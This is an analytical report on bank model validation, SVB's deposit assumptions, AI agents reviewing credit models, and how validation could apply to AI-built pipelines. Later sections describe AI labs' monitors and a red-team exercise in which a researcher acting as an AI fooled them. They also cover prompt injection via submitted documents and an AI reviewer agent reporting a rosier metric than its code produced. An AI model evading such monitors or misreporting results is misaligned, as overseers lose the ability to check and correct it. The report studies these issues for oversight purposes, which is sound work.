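The winner's curse can make recorded estimates of default risk too low even when banks' estimates are right on average. Suppose three banks estimate a company's chance of default at 1, 2 and 3 per cent, and the truth is 2 per cent. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest loan and gets the business, so the estimate on record is 1 per cent. Behn and his colleagues could not rule this out, but they found that banks charged average interest of 8.8 per cent on the loans with understated risk and 7.9 per cent on the others. A bank that believed its own low estimate would have had little reason to charge more. They could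 work out interest rates for only a small share of the loans, so this is good evidence but not proof.

In Germany, banks that could estimate more of their models' inputs themselves had lower capital requirements and higher losses, which suggests that more freedom made things worse. This is evidence against another possibility, that strict rules stopped banks from correcting models they knew to be wrong.

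Plosser and Santos considered whether weakly capitalised banks were just more relaxed about risk. They found the same link when they compared each bank with itself over time, which a fixed attitude to risk cannot explain. The link was stronger among banks that had arranged the loans themselves, which were less likely to have picked only the borrowers they felt optimistic about.

A developer can produce a biased model without breaking any rule. Suppose ten reasonable designs give capital figures that vary randomly around the correct figure, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If the developer always picks the design with the lowest figure, the bank's capital will be about 15 per cent too low on average. A validator who sees only the chosen design may find nothing wrong with it. The validator therefore also needs a record of the designs the developer rejected, as is the case with machine-learning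 models.

Validators can also check default estimates against the interest rates on individual loans, which German supervisors couldn't see. If a portfolio has unusually low default estimates and unusually high interest rates, either the loans are very profitable or the estimates are wrong.

### How much of this applies to SR 11-7?

The studies are better evidence on models under review than on SR 11-7 itself. The German banks worked under different rules. Begley and his colleagues' data run from 2002 to 2013. The Federal Reserve and OCC issued the guidance in April 2011, so only the last 11 of the 48 quarters came after it, and banks had few exceptions by then. The OCC had been asking national banks for independent validation since 2000, so some of the US models that failed in the crisis should already have been independently validated.

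Plosser and Santos have the most relevant sample, since ten of their fourteen quarters came after SR 11-7. Their results suggest that banks with little capital still gave lower estimates under the guidance. They did not compare results from before and after it, so the guidance may have reduced the bias without removing it.

None of the researchers could see the validation reports. Their studies show that model review, as banks and supervisors practised it, left large errors in place, but not how much larger the errors would have been without it.

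### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, while SR 11-7 was in force. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), SVB had put much of a large inflow of deposits into long-term securities when interest rates were low. These securities lose value when rates rise.

SVB used models to estimate how a rise in interest rates would affect its net interest income and its economic value of equity (EVE). Net interest income is the interest the bank earns minus the interest it pays, and mostly reflects the near future. EVE is the present value of what the bank will receive minus the present value of what it will pay out. GFMI, a training company, quotes SVB as saying it built these models itself from past balances and interest rates and "periodically reviewed and recalibrated" them.

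EVE depends heavily on how long the bank assumes depositors will leave their money. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of bonds and has $90 million of deposits, so its EVE is $10 million. The bonds lose 4 per cent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a two-point rise costs the bank $8 million. The bank gains on its deposits because it pays less than the new market rate on them, and the longer the deposits stay, the larger the gain.

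| How long deposits stay, on average | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Fall in EVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| They leave at once | $8.0 million | None | 80% |
| 3 years | $8.0 million | $5.4 million | 26% |
| 4.2 years | $8.0 million | $7.6 million | 4% |

In this example, assuming that deposits stay 14 months longer removes most of the reported risk, although the bank still owns the same bonds.

SVB made this kind of change in 2022, when it began to assume that deposits would provide steady funding for longer. The Washington Post (2023) reported from the bank's filings that a two-point rise in rates would have reduced a measure of its future cash flows by more than 27 per cent before the change and less than 5 per cent after it. A former employee told the newspaper that the chief financial officer, Dan Beck, had pushed for the new assumptions.

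SVB's EVE model had repeatedly shown the bank exceeding its EVE limits. The bank's risk committee knew about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did, according to *Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, a Risk.net article. Managers focused on net interest income instead. Bloomberg Law reported that SVB left EVE out of its last annual report, published two weeks before it failed, without explaining why.

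From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could pay its depositors in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that managers arranged more funding too slowly and switched to less conservative assumptions that hid some of the risk. They had also assumed that the bank's highly concentrated deposits were more stable than they turned out to be.

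The bank's supervisors did not stop any of this. According to the Federal Reserve's review, they rated SVB's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly noting weaknesses in its risk management, and they rated its liquidity strong. In its letter introducing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure on mismanagement. It also said its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough, which is credible because the Federal Reserve was criticising itself.

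The case shows how much risk one assumption can hide, but it is less clear what it shows about validation, because SVB's statement about periodic review does not establish that anyone independent tested the new deposit assumption, or that anyone with the power to reject it objected. An independent reviewer should at least have asked whether depositors' behaviour in years of low rates was a good guide to what they would do when rates rose quickly. After the London Whale losses, a Senate subcommittee had recommended investigating any model that greatly lowers a bank's reported risk. SVB's change cut the reported effect of a rate rise by more than 80 per cent, so it would have warranted investigation under that recommendation.

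### Evidence that review helps

Some evidence favours validation. In the German study, the models that supervisors had already approved were better than those not yet approved at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. Supervisors had held back models that performed poorly, so their checks may have improved the average quality of the models in use. But banks also submitted their best models first, and would probably have done so even if supervisors had been less demanding.

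The approved models were better at ranking borrowers but still gave estimates that were too low. A model can rank borrowers correctly while underestimating how often they default. If three groups of borrowers default at rates of 1, 2 and 4 per cent, a model that predicts 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent puts them in the right order, so a validator who tests only the ranking will pass it even though each prediction is half the actual rate.

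The prospect of review may also prevent the most obvious manipulation. Behn and his colleagues think German banks avoided lowering their risk estimates for existing borrowers because supervisors would have noticed a sudden fall. The banks still understated the risk of new loans.

Validators do find faults, as RMA's survey and the London Whale case showed, but neither shows whether they catch the bias in the bank's favour that the three studies found.

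A bank could investigate that with records it already has, by listing every correction that validators required in its capital models over the past five years and counting how many raised its capital requirement and how many lowered it. If developers tend to choose designs that reduce the requirement and validators are catching them, most of the corrections should have raised the requirement. An even split would suggest either that the developers' models had no bias or that the validators were missing it, and the bank could tell which by comparing the models' forecasts with actual losses.

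## Can validation be automated and stay independent?

Banks that cannot hire enough validators are automating part of the work. A program can run the same stress test on 3,000 models overnight, but someone still has to decide whether a model that fails is good enough for its purpose.

### What banks have automated so far

Standard tests are the easiest part of validation to automate, because a bank can write down in advance what counts as a pass. Dorothee Ancira, head of internal validation at Santander UK, described her bank's progress in *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a paid-for Risk.net article about a conference in July 2026. Over 18 to 24 months, the bank had automated repeatable work such as gathering the information validators need. For each type of model, its software now produces a first draft of the report, with the data to examine and the tests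 to run. Ancira said her team was only starting to think about where AI could help and how validators could become confident enough to rely on it.

Ordinary programs can catch serious faults without AI. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes several versions of an artificial credit score that approves applicants with at least 550 points. In one version, a wrong weight raises the score of someone who uses 90 per cent of their credit limit from 536 to 561, so the bank approves an applicant it meant to refuse. In another, people who use exactly 80 per cent of their limit fall into the wrong group, which understates their chance of default by 4.6 percentage points. The bank refuses them either way, so comparing only decisions would miss the fault. A program that compares scores on 40 chosen inputs finds both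 faults. A similar test might have caught the calculation error that probably halved the volatility in JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model.

Software can also monitor models. It can calculate a stability index for every model each month and alert validators directly, so the bank no longer depends on an owner or developer to report problems. But a bank that runs ten checks a month on each of 3,000 models, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, will get 300 false alarms a month, which is roughly a full-time job if each takes half an hour to dismiss.

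Language models can help draft reports. Carlos Diaz, an associate partner at McKinsey, told the same conference that agents could insert figures and write the text for a validator to review. The validator still has to check the figures, because a wrong number in a well-written report is easy to overlook.

Judging whether a model is fit for use remains mostly with people. Almost a third of the banks in Risk.net's 2026 study had partly automated their testing of generative AI, but few let a language model approve a system by itself, according to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. Krishan Kumar Sharma of Citigroup told Moody's that many institutions were writing policies on AI, including bans on using it for models behind regulatory submissions or business decisions. He calls human review the most important control against made-up answers, according to *Do banks still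 need to validate GenAI models?*

Kumari (2026) reports in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* that India's central bank now requires human oversight and output checks for AI that generates content or takes actions. These requirements would cover an AI validator built on a language model. In the United States, SR 26-2 does not cover such a validator, even when it covers the model being checked.

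### What automation could save

The published estimates of time saved come from McKinsey, which advises banks on this work. McKinsey claims that automation can cut validation time by 30 to 50 per cent. Diaz said that many banks reported turnarounds 20 to 30 per cent faster. Neither explained how the savings were measured.

If automation cut validation time by 30 per cent, the bank with 3,000 models in the earlier example would save about 3,400 of its 11,240 review-weeks a year. But McKinsey also claims that automation cuts development time by 20 to 40 per cent. Developers who save 40 per cent on each model could build two-thirds more models, while validators who save 30 per cent could review only 43 per cent more, so the validation queue would get longer.

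The case for automation is stronger on coverage and consistency. A busy validator may skip a test, and two validators may choose different tests for similar models. Software can run the same tests on every model, including the Tier 3 models that people review every few years, so the bank can compare results across its whole inventory. However, any gap in the standard tests will then appear in every review.

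### AI agents that review other agents' models

Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, built two teams of AI agents, one to develop models and one to review them. The researchers worked at Discover Financial Services, a US card lender, but used no customer data. Each agent was a language model with an assigned role, a task and tools, such as a program for running code.

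The development team had separate agents to extract data, explore it, prepare the inputs, choose and tune a model, train it, evaluate it and write the documentation. A judge agent assessed their work. The review team had its own writer and these five agents:

| Review agent | Task | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance checker | Compare the developers' documentation with a modelling guide | DeepSeek-R1 |
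| Replicator | Retrain the model with the same settings and compare results | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Conceptual soundness | Find the most influential inputs and assess whether they make sense | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Outcome analyser | Change the inputs and measure how performance changes | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Judge | Assess the other agents' work and advise a human expert | DeepSeek-R1 |

The human expert assigned every task and could add instructions or correct mistakes. Okpala and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets: 284,807 card payments, a set of credit card applications, and 32,581 loans. The outcome analyser gave numerical inputs random new values ("shifted" data) and, in a separate test, pushed inputs beyond their normal range ("extreme" data). Precision in the table is the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct, such as the share of flagged payments that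 were fraudulent.

| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: shifted | Precision: original | Precision: shifted | Precision: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 54.1% | 91% |
| Card approval | 99.9% | 99.8% | About 100% | 99.8% | Little change |
| Loan default | 93.4% | 79.1% | 97.2% | 52.2% | 96% |

Random values break the link between an input and the outcome, so any model that uses that input should get worse. The falls in precision are therefore weak evidence for Okpala and colleagues' conclusion that the fraud and loan models were vulnerable to changes in their data. The accuracy figures are even less informative, because 99.83 per cent of the payments were legitimate and a model that never flagged anything would be as accurate as the fraud model was on the shifted data.

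The card approval model's high scores deserved more suspicion. Its most influential inputs included whether applicants owned a work phone or a mobile phone and the size of their family, which seem unlikely to predict missed payments almost perfectly. Okpala and colleagues note that one class was more common than the other in the dataset, but they do not discuss whether this imbalance explains the scores. The published results also do not rule out that the inputs contained information about the outcome. Another analyst's model and an automated tool also scored about 99.9 per cent, which Okpala and colleagues took as a sign that their system was competitive, but a fault in the data preparation could have inflated all three scores.

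#### What the published log shows

Okpala and colleagues published a log of the loan model's review. Two of the four review tasks needed human correction: the replicator's code crashed, and the outcome analyser did not run the model on the changed data. The compliance checker found that the developers had closely followed the modelling guide, but an AI system had written that guide for the experiment.

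The conceptual soundness agent concluded that the model relied on sensible inputs. Two of the four most influential inputs were the loan's grade and interest rate, which a lender normally sets after judging how risky the borrower is. A validator should ask whether the bank would have those figures when it used the model, but the agent did not.

The log also contains a wrong number. The outcome analyser's code scored the model 0.766 for ranking borrowers on the shifted data (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The agent's final answer gave 0.823, which made the model look more stable. The judge's published assessment praised the agents' proficiency and did not mention the difference. Okpala and colleagues may have introduced the error when they prepared the log for publication, but they say they meticulously verified each output.

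#### What the experiment left out

Okpala and colleagues did not plant any faults for the review team to find, so nobody knows how many it would catch. They also did not compare the team with human validators or ordinary tests, or measure the time it saved. The review and development teams were not very independent, because they shared language models, the reviewers' judge was a "replica" of the developers' judge, and a human expert oversaw both. The language models are also several generations old, and newer ones may be much better at reviewing.

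### Giving an AI reviewer credit only for what it adds

Ahmadi Achachlouei argues that experiments like this can credit agents with work that ordinary software already does, and proposes running the standard tests first and counting only the faults that an agent finds beyond them. The 2026 paper tries this scoring method on six versions of the artificial credit score, which contain five faults in all. The standard tests detect three. One of the faults they miss is a group of borrowers with 45 defaults where 20 were expected, although the developers call the estimates for this group acceptable. The other is a study that lacks evidence on how one input affects different groups of people.

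Five scripts then played the part of reviewers:

| Scripted reviewer | Faults found, out of 5 | Faults beyond the standard tests, out of 2 | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats the test results | 3 | 0 | None |
| Escalates everything | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Flags every difference | 3 | 0 | 9 of 14 harmless differences reported as faults |
| Believes the developers | 3 | 0 | Accepted all 3 false claims |

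A bank that counted only the faults found would rate the four flawed reviewers equally and credit each with three faults that its own tests had already caught. The scripts test the scoring method and do not show how a real agent would perform. Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet tested a real agent, but plans a pilot with 24 agent outputs.

A small pilot cannot show that an agent is safe. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in 12 independent cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 299 cases without a serious mistake. The agent must also save enough staff time to cover its costs. With fixed costs of $100,000, running costs of $100 per review and staff time at $150 an hour, it must save 67 hours per review to break even over ten reviews, or 14 hours over 50.

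### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

A bank might hope to catch an AI reviewer's mistakes by adding another AI reviewer. Suppose each misses a fault with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, they miss faults independently, and if it is 1, they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss a fault is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss a fault, and the rest of the formula accounts for the blind spots they share. The table applies the formula to 100 faults when each reviewer misses 20 per cent of them.

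| Correlation (*r*) | Faults both miss | Extra faults the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.8 | About 17 | About 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

A second reviewer that misses more faults can therefore be more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. One that misses 40 per cent of faults, independently of the first reviewer, would leave 8 of the 100 undetected. One that misses 20 per cent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, would leave 12.

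Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help either. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if every such reviewer misses the same 11 or so of the 100 faults, and each independently misses 10 per cent of the rest. Two reviewers together would then miss 12 faults, and a hundred would still miss 11.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent by chance. In another, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

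Using models from different companies reduced agreement only slightly. In the larger set of models, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher between models from the same company and 7.6 points higher between models with the same basic design. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

The 60 per cent figure leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not a value of *r*. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring *r* when they had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, if two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults, about 14 per cent of all faults would get past both. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a mistaken human rating makes both models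 look wrong in the same direction. Rating résumés is also a different task from finding faults in a credit model.

Shared mistakes affect how one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

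Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82 per cent of questions. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. In this simple case, where both models are equally accurate and give definite answers, κ equals *r*.

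Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, passed 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 against 41 per cent). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, and the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after allowing for accuracy.

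They also compared 130 models from different developers and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. If that trend has continued, today's best models may share more blind spots than those in either study. But both studies used mostly multiple-choice questions, and a validator that can run code and examine data may find mistakes it would have missed by answering from memory. Nobody has yet published *r* for AI agents reviewing bank models.

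### Incentives, competence and influence

The people who write an AI validator's instructions may be influenced by their bonuses or by hopes of a job on the trading desk, even though the tool itself is not. A developer with access to the tool could also keep running it until it approves the model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that agents may act differently when given identical instructions. If each run has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a fault, a developer who tries five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one report that misses it. Validators should therefore control the tool and keep a record of every run.

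Developers can also influence an AI reviewer through the documents they submit. A confident claim that a model is accurate may sway it, and a document can contain hidden instructions. Ahmadi Achachlouei's design treats everything from developers as evidence to check and never as instructions to follow.

Ancira suggested that validation agents might one day also advise developers. This could prevent mistakes, but an agent that has recommended a design should not then review it. Human validators face similar pressure. *Managing AI models is reshaping three lines of defence, say banks* reports that model risk managers want to be involved during development.

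Banks can measure an AI validator's competence more easily than a person's, because they can give it hundreds of test cases and repeat them after each update. But a high score for finding coding faults does not show that it can tell whether a bond desk could sell its bonds at the prices a model assumes.

Influence is harder, because an agent's report changes nothing unless someone acts on it. Fixed software rules can help. In 2012, JPMorgan approved a VaR model although nobody had set dates for fixing its problems. If software had blocked the approval until those dates were recorded, a manager would have had to set them or openly override the rule. Under Ahmadi Achachlouei's proposal, agents could suggest findings and extra tests but could not waive a required test, set the severity of a finding or approve a model. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) similarly argues that language models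 used as judges in finance should be auditable and subordinate to the validation's aim.

### Making reviewers less alike

Ancira warned against using exactly the same AI tools for development and validation, just as a bank would not give both jobs to the same analyst. Using another company's language model for validation is a sensible start, but the measurements suggest it will not be enough.

Ordinary tests add a different kind of check because a program that recalculates a credit score does not have a language model's blind spots. Its programmer may still misunderstand the specification in the same way as the developer. When an agent finds a fault that an ordinary test could have caught, Ahmadi Achachlouei recommends adding that test to the standard set. The bank then catches the fault without relying on the agent.

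Reviewers also need different evidence, because two AI systems that read the same faulty summary of the data may make the same mistake even if they have nothing else in common. The bank can give its reviewer the original data, along with later outcomes that the developers never saw. It can also ask the reviewer to form its own estimate before reading the developers' conclusions.

Planting faults would let a bank measure the correlation directly. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted faults, including 12 that both miss, *r* is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. Such tests need careful design. Earlier versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test contained nine flaws, including wording that hinted at the answer, although each version had passed all its own checks.

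Planted faults cover only the mistakes that someone thought of, so human validators should also redo a random sample of the reviews in which the AI found nothing wrong. If they redo 60 and find no missed faults, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of all such reviews missed something the validators would have caught. The validators should not see the AI's report until they have finished, or they may repeat its mistakes.

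## What carries over to AI models made by automated pipelines?

Automated checks may not be enough if software can build models much faster than people can judge the results. An automated pipeline designs, trains and tests models with little human work on each one, often using AI agents. A bank might use one to build a separate loan-default model for every product and region, and an AI developer might use one to run the experiments behind its next general-purpose model.

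### How much AI development does AI already do?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading, or AL4, means Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, where collaborating means doing large pieces under close direction. No area reached AL5.

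Anthropic reported these figures about itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

METR, an outside non-profit that assesses risks from AI, checked a related claim by spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI's help caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.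 But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, and METR cautioned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks.

Neither measure counts finished models. An AI developer releases only a few models a year, and its reviewers are more likely to fall behind on code and experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. A bank's pipeline could produce thousands of small, finished models, so some bank practices will suit one kind of pipeline better than the other.

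### What would happen to the review queue?

The bank with 3,000 models in the earlier example adds 450 new ones a year. If a pipeline produced 100 times as many, the bank would have 45,000 to review. Even if each review took four weeks, as in Tier 3, the total would be 180,000 review-weeks a year, 16 times the bank's entire present workload. About 3,460 reviews would be open at once, or 30 for each person on a team of 115.

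McKinsey claims that automation can cut the time per review by up to half, which would still leave 90,000 review-weeks. Even if each model took only one working day to review, the bank would need about 200 full-time validators.

A bank doesn't have to use every model its pipeline builds. It could let the pipeline produce 45,000 candidates and adopt 450 of them. The number of reviews would stay the same, but validators would need a record of the search, because the best of 100 candidates usually looks better than it is. This is the simplest approach when the extra models would add little. A bank that wants to use most of the candidates has to change how it reviews them.

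### Which bank practices would still work?

#### Inventory

A pipeline can enter each model's data, code, settings and test results in the inventory as it builds the model, which is better than waiting for an analyst to report her spreadsheet. The bank can also block any model without an entry from running. Large banks record 63 fields per model. At that rate, 45,000 models would need 2.8 million fields a year, far too many for people to fill in.

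Each inventory entry should also name the pipeline version that built the model and any earlier models it came from. If validators discover that version 12 of the pipeline treats missing incomes as zero, they have to find every model that version built.

Software is worse at recording how people use a model's output, so a person would still have to report new uses. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to list the owner, provider and permissions for each use of AI, and to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions. It also warns that a vendor's product may run on AI from another company that has no contract with the bank. Two pipelines from different vendors could therefore run on the same AI and share a fault that doesn't appear in either inventory entry.

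An AI developer would need to list its agents as well as its models. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

#### Tiering by consequence

Under the OCC's 2026 framework for AI, the main tests of a system are already what could go wrong and how much it can do unsupervised. A bank has to apply these tests to a pipeline's combined output too. If 45,000 models each affect $1 million of lending, together they affect $45 billion. A bank needs to do little more under SR 26-2 than identify and monitor models it considers immaterial, so if it judged the materiality of each model separately, it might examine none of them closely.

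The pipeline should not set its own models' tiers. If its designers measure success by how many models go into use, an agent working to that target has the same reason as a human owner to choose the lowest tier. The bank could put every new model in Tier 1 by default and let a named person move whole groups of models to lower tiers.

AI developers also have to count internal uses of their models. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. A developer that assessed such a model only before release would review it after it had helped build its successor.

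#### Review before use

Anthropic already applies a form of this to its agents. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of those to people.

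According to Business Today, the second system flags one or two transcripts in 1,000, so it must read 50 million to 100 million a week. People see fewer than one in a million. That may be enough if the software picks the right 50, but the block rate can't show whether it does. A low block rate is as ambiguous as a bank's low count of rejected models, because it could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Having people read a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a week would help to show which is true.

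Checking an agent's actions is also different from checking the model it produces, because an agent can take only harmless steps and still train a credit model on the wrong data. A bank would need to check the finished model separately, at least for uses with serious consequences.

#### Authority to restrict

Rejecting one model achieves little if the pipeline can submit a slightly different version an hour later. If an automated test wrongly passes 5 per cent of faulty models and its mistakes are independent, a pipeline that submits 20 faulty variants has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Reviewers therefore need the power to limit resubmissions, stop the pipeline and suspend every model descended from a faulty one.

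Giving reviewers the formal power to refuse a model may not be enough. JPMorgan's reviewers could have refused the 2012 VaR model, but managers had already planned the bank's limits around its approval. An AI developer puts its reviewers in a similar position when it promises customers a new model by a certain date. The company could reduce the pressure on them by keeping the old model ready for use and planning for a refusal.

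#### Time-limited exceptions

A bank that lets a business use one unvalidated model for 90 days takes a limited risk. In the same period, a pipeline that produces 45,000 models a year would build about 11,000. An exception for a pipeline should therefore have a limit on the number of models, decisions or dollars involved as well as a time limit, and it should end when the first limit is reached. Software can enforce this by cutting off a model's access unless a named person renews it, but someone must still be willing to refuse the renewal.

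According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have taken specific security and monitoring steps by the time AI speeds its research enough to make two years of progress in one, rather than by a fixed date. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

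People can argue about whether a developer has crossed a threshold like this, and the developer has an interest in the answer. A deadline avoids that dispute because the date is fixed in advance. A developer could require the extra safeguards when it crosses the threshold or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

#### Audit of the reviewers

The pipeline equivalent of a bank's internal audit is to attack the monitors and see what gets through. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks doing this inside Anthropic. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because monitors can see their notes.

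This is better evidence than a block rate because METR knew what the monitors should have caught. But it depends on the notes accurately describing what the model is doing, and a later model might plan without writing everything down.

Auditors should also check that controls are switched on and cover what they are supposed to cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, says the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, which is software that screens for dangerous content. At a bank that produces 45,000 new models a year, a gap of that length would affect about 41,000 models. Sending the classifier a few known dangerous examples every day might have exposed the gap much sooner.

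### Approve the pipeline, sample its models or limit their use?

#### Approving the pipeline

Banks can already approve a range of updates to a fraud model in advance. They could extend this to a pipeline by validating the process once and defining the models it may produce. For example, a bank might let its pipeline build models for personal loans of up to $5,000, using 60 listed inputs and two readable model designs. A person would review any model outside those limits.

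Validators would test the pipeline by giving it datasets with known faults. They might prepare 100, some with incorrect incomes and others with an input that reveals whether the borrower later defaulted. If the pipeline builds and approves models from ten of them, its own checks miss about 10 per cent of such faults. Greenberg Traurig recommends writing down an AI system's limits in testable terms, including when it must stop and ask.

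Approval of a pipeline covers only the version that validators tested, and a pipeline that uses a vendor's language model can change whenever the vendor updates that model. Restricting what the pipeline may produce is therefore safer than relying on it to always follow the approved steps.

METR has taken a similar approach to AI developers. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, rather than for a single model. This makes sense where a company's agents, monitors and unreleased models affect one another. It also makes it harder to say what the assessment approves, since the company can change any of these soon afterwards.

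#### Inspecting random samples

Sampling saves the most work. If a fraction *p* of the pipeline's models are faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no faulty model is:

(1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of models are faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a random sample of 299 is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. So if validators review 299 models drawn at random and find no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. At four weeks each, these reviews take 1,196 review-weeks, compared with 180,000 for reviewing every model.

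But 1 per cent of 45,000 is 450 models, as many as the bank now adds in a year. The calculation also assumes that validators catch every fault. If they catch only half, a true fault rate of 2 per cent would look like 1 per cent, so a clean sample supports a weaker conclusion.

The models must also be drawn independently. Suppose validators find it easier to take ten batches of 30 models, each from a single run of the pipeline. If one model in a run is faulty, the others probably are too. A standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the batch size and *ρ* is the correlation between faults within a batch. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 models provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones.

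| How validators obtained a clean sample | Fault rate they can rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 299 models at random, every fault recognised | Above 1% |
| 299 models at random, half of faults recognised | Above 2% |
| 299 models at random, a fifth of faults recognised | Above 5% |
| 10 batches of 30, correlation of 0.5 within each | Above about 15% |

Even a perfectly random sample can miss faults the models share, such as an optimistic forecast of house prices. All 299 sampled models may pass while prices are rising, even if all 45,000 would fail when prices fall. Sampling more models from the same pipeline would not help. Validators would have to test the assumption about prices, for instance by running the models on data from an earlier crash.

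Random sampling can show that a pipeline usually produces sound models, but it is a poor way to find rare, severe failures. Suppose five of the 45,000 models have a fault that could cost the bank $1 billion. A random sample of 299 has only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, validators would have to review about 20,000 models.

#### Limiting use until evidence accumulates

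The bank could also let new models make only small decisions at first. In 2024 Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, proposed a similar approach for banks' use of AI generally. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he described AI as moving from providing information, to assisting people, to acting for them, and he wanted banks to have controls and clear accountability in place before each step.

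The limit has to apply to all of a pipeline's models together. A cap of $1 million per model still allows $45 billion in total across 45,000 models, while a cap of $100 million on the whole pipeline stays the same however many models it builds. The bank can raise the cap as good results come in.

Those results may come too slowly. A bank may wait two years for a default model's first full result. In that time, the pipeline would build another 90,000 models, perhaps with a different method, and the evidence would be about a version of the pipeline no longer in use. To get results for a version it still uses, the bank would have to keep that version running unchanged, even though newer ones might be more accurate.

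#### Combining them

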